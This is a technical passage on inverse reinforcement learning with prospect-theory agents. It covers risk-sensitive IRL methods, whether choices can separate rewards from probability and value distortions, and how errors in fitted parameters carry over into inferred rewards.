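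Suppose a route has ten junctions, each with a 1% risk of a collision that costs 1,000 and ends the trip. The chance of a collision on the route is 9.6%. A driver with the 1992 median parameters who considers the route as a whole gives this chance a weight of 0.17 and would accept a sure loss of 130 to avoid the route. If the same driver weights the risk separately at each junction, the total weight on a collision is 0.33, and the driver would accept a sure loss of 287. An analyst who knows every parameter but wrongly assumes that the driver considers the route as a whole would infer from the 287 that a collision costs about 2,200.

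Some evidence suggests that people consider stages separately. Kahneman and Tversky described a game that has a 75% chance of ending immediately and otherwise offers a choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. Respondents had to choose before the game began, so their overall options were a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. When asked to choose directly between those two chances, 65% had preferred the 4,000. In the two-stage game, 78% chose the 3,000, as if they were ignoring the first stage.

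*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies two further difficulties. An algorithm that maximises CPT value has to estimate the whole distribution of the total reward, whereas an ordinary one needs only the average. The best policy may also be random. For example, a person with the 1992 median parameters might choose between a 50% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of 150, which have CPT values of 24.2 and 23.9. Tossing a fair coin to decide between them gives a 12.5% chance of 150 and a 25% chance of 100, which has a value of 25.7. The mixture is worth more to this person because it contains a small chance of the larger prize, and small chances get extra weight. A learner that uses the logistic choice rule would wrongly treat this deliberate variation as noise.

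The reference point can also move during the sequence. A driver running ten minutes late may judge the next delay against the arrival time they first planned or the one they now expect. The learner has to assume a rule for how r0 changes, and a wrong rule can make it mistake gains for losses at every later step.

### Treating surprises as gains and losses

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems by applying the value function to surprises. They model the person as a Q-learner, who improves an estimate of each Q(s, a) through experience. After each step, the learner computes the temporal-difference error,

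y = r + d × (value of the best action in s') − Q(s, a),

which is positive if the step turned out better than expected. Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction of y to the old estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar's version adds a fraction of v(y) instead. The person's current expectation thus serves as the reference point and moves with experience. Learning settles where the average of v(y) is zero.

The collision example shows how this differs from CPT. A person faces a single 1% risk of losing 1,000, and q is the loss they come to expect from it. Usually nothing happens, which is better than expected by q. Occasionally there is a collision, which is worse than expected by 1,000 − q. With the 1992 values of alpha, beta and lambda, the estimate settles when

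0.99 × q^0.88 = 0.01 × 2.25 × (1,000 − q)^0.88,

so q is about 13.4. This person would accept a sure loss of 13.4 to avoid the risk, compared with 25.55 under CPT. Loss aversion now affects the answer, although it cancelled out when the reference point was fixed at having no loss. With lambda at 1, q would be only 5.4.

The average in this calculation uses the true probabilities, so the model does not use w. It accounts for risk with a measure from finance called utility-based shortfall. The value of an action is the largest amount z that one can subtract from each of its outcomes while keeping the average of v(outcome − z) at or above a chosen level, here zero. Ratliff and Mazumdar note that such a measure can also capture distorted probabilities when there are only two outcomes.

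With the usual parameters, however, the model distorts small chances of gain in the wrong direction. It values a 1% chance of 100 at about 0.2, less than its average of 1, while CPT makes it as good as a sure 3.7. To represent someone who would pay even the average for this lottery ticket, the learner would have to raise alpha to about 1.2, with the other parameters fixed. The fitted v would then be convex for gains, whereas prospect theory describes it as concave.

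The power function in v also causes a numerical problem. When alpha is below 1, the slope of v is infinite at the reference point, where every surprise ends up if learning goes well. The size of each learning step has to shrink as the steepest slope grows, so the calculation can become extremely slow. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore add a small constant c. For gains, the new function is proportional to

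(y + c)^alpha − c^alpha,

and the formula for losses changes in the same way. If alpha is 0.88 and c is 0.01, the slope at zero is about 1.5. The function keeps its shape elsewhere, and it approaches the original one as c approaches zero.

The inverse problem is to find the parameters of v that make the observed actions most likely, assuming the person is Boltzmann-rational. Improving an estimate of these parameters requires the derivative of Q with respect to each one. Q comes from a recursion, so there is no formula for this derivative, but differentiating the recursion gives a second recursion whose unknown is the derivative.

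Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that both recursions are contractions under certain conditions on v and the rewards. Applying a contraction to any two guesses brings them closer, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point within the allowed range. The proof covers the rate of change almost everywhere, with exceptions such as points where two actions tie for best. The proof does not guarantee that the search finds the best parameters, so Ratliff and Mazumdar start each search from several random points.

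The learner is given the reward throughout and estimates alpha, beta and two scale factors, one for gains and one for losses, whose ratio is lambda when alpha equals beta. The correction used in health studies does the opposite, with analysts assuming the distortion and solving for the utility. The same gradient calculation could include unknown reward weights, since they also affect behaviour through Q, but Ratliff and Mazumdar did not test this.

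### Grid worlds and taxi prices

In the main test, a simulated agent crosses a grid and can move in eight directions. It moves in the direction it chooses 93% of the time and in each of the other directions 1% of the time. The reward is 1 at the goal, −1 at a trap, and either 0.1 or −0.1 in every other cell. Five types of agent, from risk-seeking to strongly loss averse, each produce 1,000 paths for the learner.

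Ratliff and Mazumdar compared the learned policy with the true one by total variation distance, which is 0 if the action probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the five agents, the average distance ranged from 0.010 to 0.013 with the adjusted v and from 0.015 to 0.047 with the original power function. In every case the learner reproduced the agent's most likely path.

None of these five agents had the shape that prospect theory describes, with exponents below 1 for both gains and losses. A further test included an agent that did, with an alpha of 0.7, a beta of 0.9 and losses scaled by 2. From 10,000 of its paths, both versions of the power function came within 0.015 of the true policy. An exponential function, which can only bend in one direction, had an average distance of 0.054 but still reproduced the agent's most likely path. Predicting the usual route is therefore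 weak evidence that a learner has the right v. For the agents with prospect-theory value functions, Ratliff and Mazumdar report only how close the policies were, not how accurately alpha or lambda was recovered.

The amount of data needed could also be a problem, since few people will demonstrate the same journey a thousand times. In a separate test with exponential agents, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so halving the error took about four times as many paths.

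The second example concerns passengers who can take a ride now or wait for a lower price. Ratliff and Mazumdar built the MDP from Uber travel times and prices in Washington, D.C. The price multiplier can be 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2, and can change at random every three minutes. At a multiplier of 2.2, for instance, there is a 55% chance that it will stay there and a 9% chance that it will fall to 1.0. The reward for riding is the passenger's satisfaction, which declines with time, minus the fare. Waiting carries a small penalty, and a passenger who waits until the end has to ride whatever the price.

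The learned policies were again close to the true ones, with average distances of 0.006 to 0.013 for the power function. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to ride immediately. The effect of risk aversion is unclear, because the paper's text links it to riding sooner but a figure caption links it to riding less. Ratliff and Mazumdar used real prices but simulated the passengers, so the example does not show that the model fits people's actual decisions about taxis.

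They also set the reference point for surprises to zero in all these tests. In the later journal version, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) drop the taxi example and list estimating the reference point as an open question. Nar, Ratliff and Sastry (2017) had already studied that problem for a person who makes decisions in sequence, in *Learning prospect theory value function and reference point*.

In the surprise model, raising the reference point for surprises by 0.1 has exactly the same effect as subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every step. Someone who seems disappointed by each ordinary step might expect too much or might find each step unpleasant. No method for inferring the reward can distinguish these possibilities, although a learner that already knew the reward could.

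### Two people who anticipate each other

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) estimate an unknown reward in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*. They simulate two people who must leave a room through different doors without bumping into obstacles or each other. Each person knows the layout, so the only uncertainty is what the other will do.

The model limits how deeply people reason about each other. A level-0 player simply responds to the other's planned move. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1. These assumptions give each player a probability for every move the other might make. The player then applies CPT at each step:

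V(s) = highest value, over the player's own actions, of the sum of [decision weight × (r + d × V(s'))^alpha].

The sum is over the other player's possible moves, and Tian and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1. Like the driver who considers each junction separately, these players never weight the probability of a whole sequence of events.

Applying the power function v at every step has the side effect of making the player look impatient, because v is curved. With alpha at 0.7, a reward of 100 has a felt value of about 25 when it is one step away. When it is three steps away, the player raises it to the power 0.7 three times, which leaves about 4.9 even without discounting or any other rewards. If a real person applied v only once, to the final result, a learner using this model could mistake their patience for a higher reward.

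The recursion converges only under restrictive conditions. Tian and colleagues require every reward to be at least 1, because the slope of the power function is at most alpha from there upward. This solves the same problem as Ratliff and Mazumdar's small constant, but it rules out losses. A collision in the simulation has the lowest possible reward, 1, so it counts as a small gain. Lambda, beta and delta never enter the calculation, so the method can't infer loss aversion.

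A second condition ensures that the gradient calculation converges. With a minimum reward of 1 and alpha at 0.7, this condition requires the highest reward to be less than 1.43/d. If d were 0.9, the reward for the best position in the room could be at most about 1.6 times the reward for a collision. An application in which a collision is hundreds of times worse than a delay would be far outside this range.

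Within these limits, the learner estimates the reward of each of 25 positions for both players, along with gamma, and holds alpha fixed. The players' levels of reasoning are unknown, so the learner starts by treating them as equally likely, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each move, and averages over them to compute the likelihood of the next move.

Tian and colleagues generated 100 pairs of paths from players with a gamma of 0.5 and randomly chosen levels. The learner identified the level correctly in 86% of cases for one player and 92% for the other. The table compares the learner's reward estimates with those of a risk-neutral IRL method. A correlation of 1 means that the learned and true rewards rise and fall together perfectly.

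| Agreement with the true rewards | Method with CPT and levels of reasoning | Risk-neutral method |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, linear correlation | 0.865 | 0.615 |
| Player 2, linear correlation | 0.893 | 0.462 |
| Player 1, rank correlation | 0.824 | 0.529 |
| Player 2, rank correlation | 0.763 | 0.471 |

The new method's average linear correlation was 0.879, against 0.538 for the risk-neutral method. This is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from CPT, because the risk-neutral method also ignores levels of reasoning and learns each player's reward separately, as if that player knew the other's path in advance. A fairer comparison would keep the rest of the new model and set alpha and gamma to 1. The demonstrations also came from the model that the new method assumes, which gives it an advantage it would not have with real people.

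Correlation is a lenient measure for this purpose too, because it stays the same if a learner doubles every reward or adds 10 to all of them, even though either change can alter the player's choices under this model.

The simulations also suggest that a person's treatment of risk can be hard to tell apart from their depth of reasoning. Without CPT, two level-1 players often collided because each expected the other to give way. Probability weighting made them underweight the likely event that the other would yield, so they became more cautious and left the room successfully more often. Level-2 players are already cautious because each expects the other to be aggressive. Probability weighting made them overweight the small chance that the other would yield, and they collided more often. A person who waits at a doorway may therefore have reasoned further ahead or distorted a probability.

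Tian and colleagues list an application to real driving data as future work. They also cite a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues that used CPT to model interactions between drivers. Sun and colleagues assumed a Stackelberg game, in which one player acts first and the other responds.

### Other ways to account for risk

Some IRL researchers use coherent risk measures instead of prospect theory, as in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017). A coherent risk measure has four properties. An option with better outcomes in every case is never riskier, adding a sure amount to every outcome changes the risk by that amount, and doubling the stakes doubles the risk. A mixture of two positions is also never riskier than the corresponding average of their separate risks. One example is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. For a 1% chance of losing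 1,000, that average is a loss of 200, so a person who uses this measure would accept a sure loss of up to 200 to avoid it.

These measures suit sequences better than CPT does. Because they leave a sure amount unchanged, a person can apply them at every step, and with a discount factor below 1 the recursion converges without having to avoid losses or adjust a slope. But they describe a narrower range of behaviour. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes, for example, assigns no value to a 1% chance of winning 100. These measures also can't explain why most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents gambled to avoid a sure loss of 3,000, because the gamble had the worse average and the measures value it even lower than that average.

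Ratliff and Mazumdar describe their shortfall measure as coherent, but with an S-shaped v it can lack the property about mixtures. Suppose v is the square root of a gain, and minus the square root of a loss. With three equally likely events, payoffs of 1, 1 and −4 are just acceptable, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. So are payoffs of 1, −4 and 1. Averaging the two sets gives 1, −1.5 and −1.5, which is not acceptable. The convergence proof doesn't depend on this property, but the example shows that a model must give up coherence to represent people who take risks to escape losses.

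Ratliff and Mazumdar also criticise earlier work with coherent risk measures for not separating the reward from the way the person makes decisions. The criticism is fair, since a large penalty for collision and a pessimistic risk measure both produce careful driving. Their own method avoids this problem only because the reward is known.

A model can also keep the standard recursion and distort only the final choice. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), players in repeated games learn ordinary expected payoffs by Q-learning and apply prospect theory only when they pick an action. This would make IRL much easier, because standard algorithms could compute Q for each candidate reward. But the distortion would not affect any risk that Q has already averaged out. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 several steps ahead would enter the choice as an expected loss of about 10, and the person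 would not overweight it. The inferred penalty for a rare event therefore depends heavily on whether people distort the risk while they learn or only when they choose.

A learner can also infer a distortion that isn't there. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) analyses an agent with linear rewards and no built-in risk preference, which must avoid a state it can never leave. Maximising expected reward is enough to make the agent more sensitive to losses than to gains. Its value function is convex near that state and concave further away, and its preference between safe and risky actions reverses as prospect theory predicts.

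Suppose a self-employed courier has savings of 50. If the money runs out, the courier loses the van, and with it future earnings of 1,000. The courier can take a gamble with an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50. Its average gain is 25, but it also brings a 50% chance of losing the van, so the courier should refuse. An analyst who sees only the gamble would attribute the refusal to loss aversion and could then "correct" a preference that was right. An IRL method that included the van in its model could explain the refusal without loss aversion. The 2026 analysis is not meant to explain human behaviour in general, and it leaves out probability weighting and reference points.

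## Whether choices can separate the reward from the distortion

An analyst who learned about the courier's van would no longer mistake the refusal for loss aversion. But two people can make the same choice in every situation anyone could put to them, even though different things are good for them. Unlimited choice data can't tell them apart, so the reward isn't identifiable. Under prospect theory, the reward is hard to separate from the value function v, while probability weighting is easier to identify.

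### Two people who always choose alike

Anna and Ben both face the earlier gamble, an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50. Anna follows the 1992 medians, and her reward equals the money she wins or loses. Ben weights probabilities as Anna does, but his v does not distort rewards. Winning x gives him a reward of x^0.88 and losing x gives him −2.25 × x^0.88, so losing an amount harms him more than winning the same amount helps him.

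| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of winning 100 | 100 | 57.5 |
| Reward of losing 50 | −50 | −70.4 |
| Felt value of winning 100 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Felt value of losing 50 | −70.4 | −70.4 |
| CPT value of the gamble | −7.7 | −7.7 |
| Expected reward of the gamble | 25 | −6.4 |

Anna and Ben both refuse the gamble. They would agree about any other gamble too, because every sum of money has the same felt value for both. If they have the same kappa, they also slip equally often. Yet an adviser who removes the distortion and then maximises expected reward should tell Anna to accept and Ben to refuse.

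The example is a case of a general result. Measure rewards from the reference point, so that R stands for R(o) − r0, and let f be any strictly increasing function with f(0) = 0. Replace R with f(R), and replace v with a function that first undoes f and then applies v. The felt value of each outcome is then

v(f⁻¹(f(R))) = v(R),

the same as before. The function f keeps the outcomes in order and keeps gains as gains, so the decision weights stay the same as well. Every V is unchanged, and so is every choice. Choices therefore reveal only the composite v(R), and that only up to its unit.

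Ben's reward comes from using Anna's v as f, which moves all of her curvature and loss aversion into the reward. Another f would move only part of them. For example, someone with a lambda of 1 and exponents of 0.88 would also choose exactly as Anna does if losing 50 were as bad for them as winning 126 is good.

The function f can't change the order of the rewards, so choices between sure outcomes still reveal how much money would make up for an hour of pain. Only the sizes of the differences between rewards remain undetermined.

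*Measuring Loss Aversion under Ambiguity* (2016) describes a method for observing prospect theory "completely", including loss aversion, when the probabilities are unknown. Such a method measures the composite of reward and distortion, so it would show the same loss aversion in Anna and Ben.

### Why probability weighting is different

The weighting function w is recoverable because an analyst can see the stated probabilities and vary them while the outcomes stay the same. In *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, Chateauneuf and Wakker (1999) prove that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, CPT describes them with a unique w+, a unique w−, and a value function that is unique up to a positive factor. In their theorem, the value function applies directly to outcomes such as money, so it corresponds to the composite v(R).

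The conditions are that the person can rank all prospects without contradiction, that small changes in outcomes don't cause jumps in preference, that better outcomes make a prospect better, and that tradeoffs are consistent. Consistency here means that comparisons of the kind Wakker and Deneffe used never show one difference in value to be both larger and smaller than another. The theorem also assumes that the status quo is known and fixed, and that the whole ranking of prospects is available. *Recovering utility* (2023) warns that utilities fitted to ever larger finite datasets may not converge to the right answer, even when the whole ranking would determine it uniquely.

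Varying the probabilities is not always enough. Suppose every option offers a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing. The value of an option is then w(p) × v(x), and squaring both functions leaves the options in the same order. A person whose w and v are the squares of Anna's will therefore make the same choices as Anna. Both find an even chance of 100 or nothing as good as a sure 37. But if the gamble pays either 100 or 50, Anna finds it as good as a sure 70.5 and the other person as good as a sure 61. Questions with two different gains can separate w from the composite because any weight taken from one gain goes to the other. *Theory as data compression* (2026) makes the related point that the flexibility of a model of risky choice depends on the lotteries in the experiment.

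The weights can also help locate r0. In an even chance between two gains, Anna gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42, but between two losses she gives it a weight of 0.55. If both outcomes move down together, the change in weights shows where gains turn into losses.

All this requires people to know and believe the stated probabilities. Nobody tells a driver the risk of a collision at a junction. If the driver thinks it is q, their choices depend on w(q), so overestimating the risk and overweighting it look the same in those choices. With the 1992 medians, a driver who correctly puts the risk at 1% weights it like someone who puts it at 4% and does not distort probabilities.

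*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences and beliefs from sequences of decisions. In both fields, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and researchers generally assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. When a driver overweights a risk, an analyst who makes this assumption has to attribute the overweighting to the driver's beliefs or reward function.

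Rawat and Rust also describe the largest published application of IRL they know of, which learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Such a system may do well without separating reward from distortion, as long as it recommends the kinds of routes people already choose.

Data from many people raise another difficulty if the analyst can't follow individuals from one question to the next. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) studies choices among risky options with three possible prizes. If everyone maximises expected utility, the proportions choosing each option reveal how preferences vary in the population. Without expected utility, they may not. They do under one alternative, weighted utility theory, if people also prefer better chances of better prizes. The paper does not establish whether they do under theories that weight outcomes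 by rank, as CPT does.

### Assumptions that break the tie

To choose between Anna's reward and Ben's, an analyst has to bring in something that their choices among gambles don't show.

Reward learners often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the robot study by Tung and colleagues. If the features vary enough, this means f must be a straight line, so the learner attributes any bend in felt value to v. Suppose a patient's choices show that four hours of pain relief have less than twice the felt value of two. The learner infers a curved v and corrects for it as a distortion, but the later hours may really help less because the patient sleeps through them. Adding the square of the hours as a feature would allow for this, but it would also bring back some of the ambiguity.

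An analyst can also separate the reward from the distortion by using outcomes whose worth is already known. If the analyst knows that small sums of money are worth their face value to Anna, her choices about money reveal her v, which the analyst can then undo in her choices about health. But the analyst needs evidence of what the money is worth to her that doesn't come from those same choices. The analyst must also assume that Anna reacts to gains and losses in health as she does to those in money. That assumption would be false for Ben, and nothing in his choices would reveal the mistake.

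An analyst can also fix v in advance. If the reward can take any form, this means fixing v's parameters as well as its formula. For gains, squaring the reward and halving alpha leaves every choice the same. So does multiplying all losses by 2.51 and lowering lambda from 2.25 to 1. The analyst therefore has to take the parameter values from another source, as the health researchers did with the 1992 medians. Any difference between the patient's parameters and the median student's then ends up in the patient's inferred reward.

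A less demanding assumption is that the reward has no kink at the reference point. Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, divide a person's attitude to risk into basic utility, probability weighting and loss aversion. Their index compares the slope of utility just below the reference point with the slope just above it. If basic utility is smooth there, the whole change in slope can be attributed to loss aversion. But the reward of a tenant who has exactly enough for the rent does have a kink at that point, because losing a little money could mean eviction, while gaining a little wouldn't change much.

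Observing the same person at several reference points provides evidence that none of these assumptions can, because curvature in v moves with r0 and curvature in the reward does not. Suppose Anna and Ben both become 1,000 richer and get used to it, and Ben's reward depends on his total money above the old level. Anna still values an even chance of another 100 or nothing as much as a sure 37. Ben values it as much as a sure 42, because his reward curve is almost straight at the higher level.

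Kahneman and Tversky's two problems with a gift were similar because the reference point moved while the possible final amounts stayed the same. The analyst must know the reference point r0 each time and assume that the reward did not change with it. That assumption fails if a loss is bad in itself. Whether the feeling of loss belongs in the reward is a separate question.

Even observing choices as r0 moves may not separate the reward from the distortion, because choices at each reference point determine felt values only up to a scale factor. Suppose one person has a reward of e^m for an amount of money m, in suitable units, and a power function for v. Another has a reward of m and, for gains, v(x) = (e^x − 1)^alpha, with a matching formula for losses. Their felt values differ only by a scale factor at each reference point, so they always prefer the same options. They would differ only in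 how consistently they chose those options, if kappa stayed constant as r0 moved.

### Neither behaviour nor simplicity selects the right explanation

All of the above assumes CPT. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an analyst who assumes nothing about how a person turns wants into actions. They call that process a planner. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each state. They also suppose that the analyst knows the policy perfectly, so further observation could not help.

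Any reward can then explain any policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy the person follows. An assistant trying to serve the person under these conditions also can't guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall from the best it could have done. Whatever it does, some possible reward would make its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

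One would normally reject such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any valid pair of planner and reward generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
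- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they do perform, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the one with the lowest immediate reward.

The person's choices also fit an explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want and plans in the opposite way. Reversing both the reward and the planning makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity can't rule out this explanation, even if it is measured by the program's running time as well as its length.

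Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to define what counts as irrational, which people disagree about. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the formal results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the correct reward and its opposite remain about equally simple, which is still a problem.

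Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, given the odds, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and her call fits both. Knowing the procedure in her head could show which reward she has, if one also knew what each part of it meant. Seeing her play when she knew Bob's cards would help in practice, but they point out that people who draw conclusions from such behaviour already make many assumptions about what others want and how they think. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation can replace them.

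CPT is a strong assumption of this kind. It requires felt value to rise with reward, which excludes the mirror image and anyone who ignores or minimises their reward. Attaching rewards to outcomes excludes the person who only wants to do what they do. Neither condition excludes Anna or Ben. Simplicity doesn't help to choose between them, since the same formula describes Anna's distortion and Ben's reward.

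### Learning the distortion from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested weaker assumptions by training a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn a person's biases without a formula for them. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, and others were over- or underconfident that a move would take them where they intended. Each type also had a noisy version. None followed prospect theory, though the over- and underconfidence resembles probability weighting.

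The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption can't rule out the mirror image, in which the person has the opposite rewards and plans to minimize them, so Shah and colleagues added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in the rest. In the other, it was given no rewards, and the researchers assumed that people are close to optimal. This version started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

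The table shows how much true reward an agent collected by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people. The last column shows how often each method predicted the moves of an optimal person after the walls in the grid changed.

| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
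| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best but learned an almost worthless reward. Accurate prediction in new environments therefore doesn't prove that a learner has correctly separated the effects of reward and bias on behaviour.

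Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful methods because a neural network plans only approximately. When the person was optimal, an exact planner collected 98.1% of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87%. The researchers concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, and their detailed results support this for people who choose consistently. But when an optimal person's choices were noisy, the exact planner collected only 8.7%, and its average over all 12 kinds of person was 71.9%, lower than the average for either learned planner.

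Assuming known rewards would separate Anna from Ben, for the reason given earlier. Assuming that people are close to optimal favours Ben's explanation, because that explanation needs no distortion in v. A learner that starts from an optimal planner is therefore likely to mistake Anna's loss aversion for part of her reward.

### What uncertain choices reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives a more hopeful result. It shows that decisions under uncertainty can reveal preferences that obvious decisions do not. In its main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who is not having one costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c. A doctor who minimises expected cost treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. The learner is given each patient's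 probability and looks for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

To estimate c to within e, with a probability of at least 1 − h, the learner needs no more than

ln(2/h) / (D × e)

decisions, where D is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then D is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. With a tenth as many borderline cases, the number rises to about 740. If every diagnosis is certain, all doctors act alike whatever their c, and no amount of data reveals it.

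Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to doctors who ignore some of the evidence, such as a test result. The learner can still recover c if it knows which evidence the doctor uses. Under further conditions it can recover c without knowing this, but it may need far more decisions. Laidlaw and Russell assume that doctors minimise expected cost given the evidence they use, and leave prospect theory to future work.

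The consequences of relaxing that assumption are easy to work out for a doctor who takes a correct decision as the reference point. Both possible mistakes are losses, so lambda cancels. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula for w−, the doctor begins to treat at the probability q for which

q / (1 − q) = [c / (1 − c)]^(beta/delta).

Let c be 0.1, so that missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. With the 1992 medians, the doctor begins to treat when the probability of a heart attack reaches 5.7%. The learner takes this threshold to be c and estimates that a missed heart attack is 16.5 times as bad. Observing more decisions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If beta and delta were equal, the curvature of v and the probability weighting would cancel, and the estimate would be right.

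So a learner can still find the doctor's threshold from borderline cases, but the threshold no longer equals c. If the learner knows the ratio of beta to delta, it can calculate c from the threshold. Otherwise it has to infer both c and the ratio from the threshold alone, which requires some of the assumptions described above.

A distortion can even help the learner infer the reward if the learner knows what the distortion is, as it did with the short-sighted drivers that Chan and colleagues simulated. In another of their examples, an optimist risks falling into a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, while a rational person stays away regardless of which reward is larger, so only the optimist's choice shows which one is larger.

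### Combining imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also tries to avoid a detailed model of the bias, by using several people. The method needs an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible expected reward. For each person, it finds all the reward functions under which that person's behaviour stays within the limit, then keeps only those that are possible for everyone. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

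Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards favour the right behaviour if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. Demonstrators who are all far from optimal can also suffice if their behaviour is varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward. Methods that fit one reward by maximum entropy or by ranking the demonstrators can keep a constant error in cases where the new method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Some ambiguity remains because a reward that scores everything equally makes everyone optimal, so additional criteria are needed to exclude it.

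The guarantees hold only if the stated limits are correct, and setting the limit correctly for Anna and Ben requires already knowing how much of the refusal is a mistake. Anna gives up an expected reward of 25 by refusing the gamble, while Ben gives up nothing. A limit of zero would therefore exclude Anna's reward, and a limit of 25 or more would allow both. Adding more people who refuse for the same reason as Anna would not help, because their choices would also be compatible with Ben's reward.

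## How errors in the fitted distortion carry over into the inferred reward

An analyst who has accepted enough assumptions to separate Anna's reward from her distortion still needs values for alpha, beta, lambda, gamma and delta, and those values will be somewhat wrong. The learner adjusts the reward until the model fits the choices, so errors in the parameters cause errors in the inferred reward. The size of the reward error depends on which parameter is wrong and which questions Anna answered.

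### What a wrong parameter does to the reward

Let R be the true size of a loss, measured from the reference point, and let a prime mark the learner's values. If the person faces the loss with probability p, the learner settles on the R' for which

w'(p) × lambda' × R'^beta' = w(p) × lambda × R^beta.

Solving for R' gives

R' = R^(beta/beta') × [lambda × w(p) / (lambda' × w'(p))]^(1/beta').

For gains, lambda drops out and alpha replaces beta. In the examples below, the person follows the 1992 medians.

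If the learner uses an alpha of 0.80 instead of 0.88 and has everything else right, the inferred reward R' is R^1.1. The error vanishes at a reward of 1, so it depends on the unit. For a true reward of £100, the learner infers £158 if rewards are measured in pounds, but 25,119 pence, or £251, if they are measured in pence. The error in the ratio of two rewards does not depend on the unit. The learner always infers that a reward twice as large as another is 2.14 times as large, and that one a hundred times as large is 158 times as large. It therefore exaggerates large rewards relative to small ones.

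An error in lambda scales all inferred losses by the same factor, (lambda/lambda')^(1/beta). If a person's lambda is 2.25 and the learner assumes 1.5, it infers losses about 59% larger than they are. The learner could just as plausibly assume a lambda that is too high. Gächter and colleagues (2021) estimated a median lambda of 1.33 from choices about small even-chance gambles, and consider 2.25 probably too high. If a person's lambda is 1.33 and the learner assumes 2.25, it infers losses at 55% of their true size. This error matters only when the person weighs losses against gains, because lambda cancels when every outcome is a loss.

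The effect of an error in delta depends on the probability. The table shows what a learner infers about a loss of 1,000 if it uses a delta of 0.80 instead of 0.69.

| Probability of the loss in the question | Inferred size of the loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,352 |
| 1% | 1,722 |
| 10% | 1,205 |
| 30% | 1,004 |
| 50% | 932 |

For small probabilities, w(p) is close to p^delta, so R' is roughly R × p^(−(delta' − delta)/beta). Each tenfold drop in the probability raises the estimate by about another third, without limit. A delta of 0.80 is close to the median of 0.84 that Lipman and colleagues measured, so it is not extreme.

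Errors in different parameters can also multiply. Suppose a learner has fitted beta at 0.80, lambda at 1.5 and delta at 0.80. From the gain that would make up for a 1% risk of losing 1,000, it infers that the loss is about 6,020. Other errors partly cancel. For example, a lambda that is too high would offset a delta that is too high when the questions are about rare losses, but not when they are about common ones.

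### When the error changes a decision

Errors in alpha and lambda do not change the ranking of sure outcomes, so a system that chooses only between sure outcomes can tolerate them.

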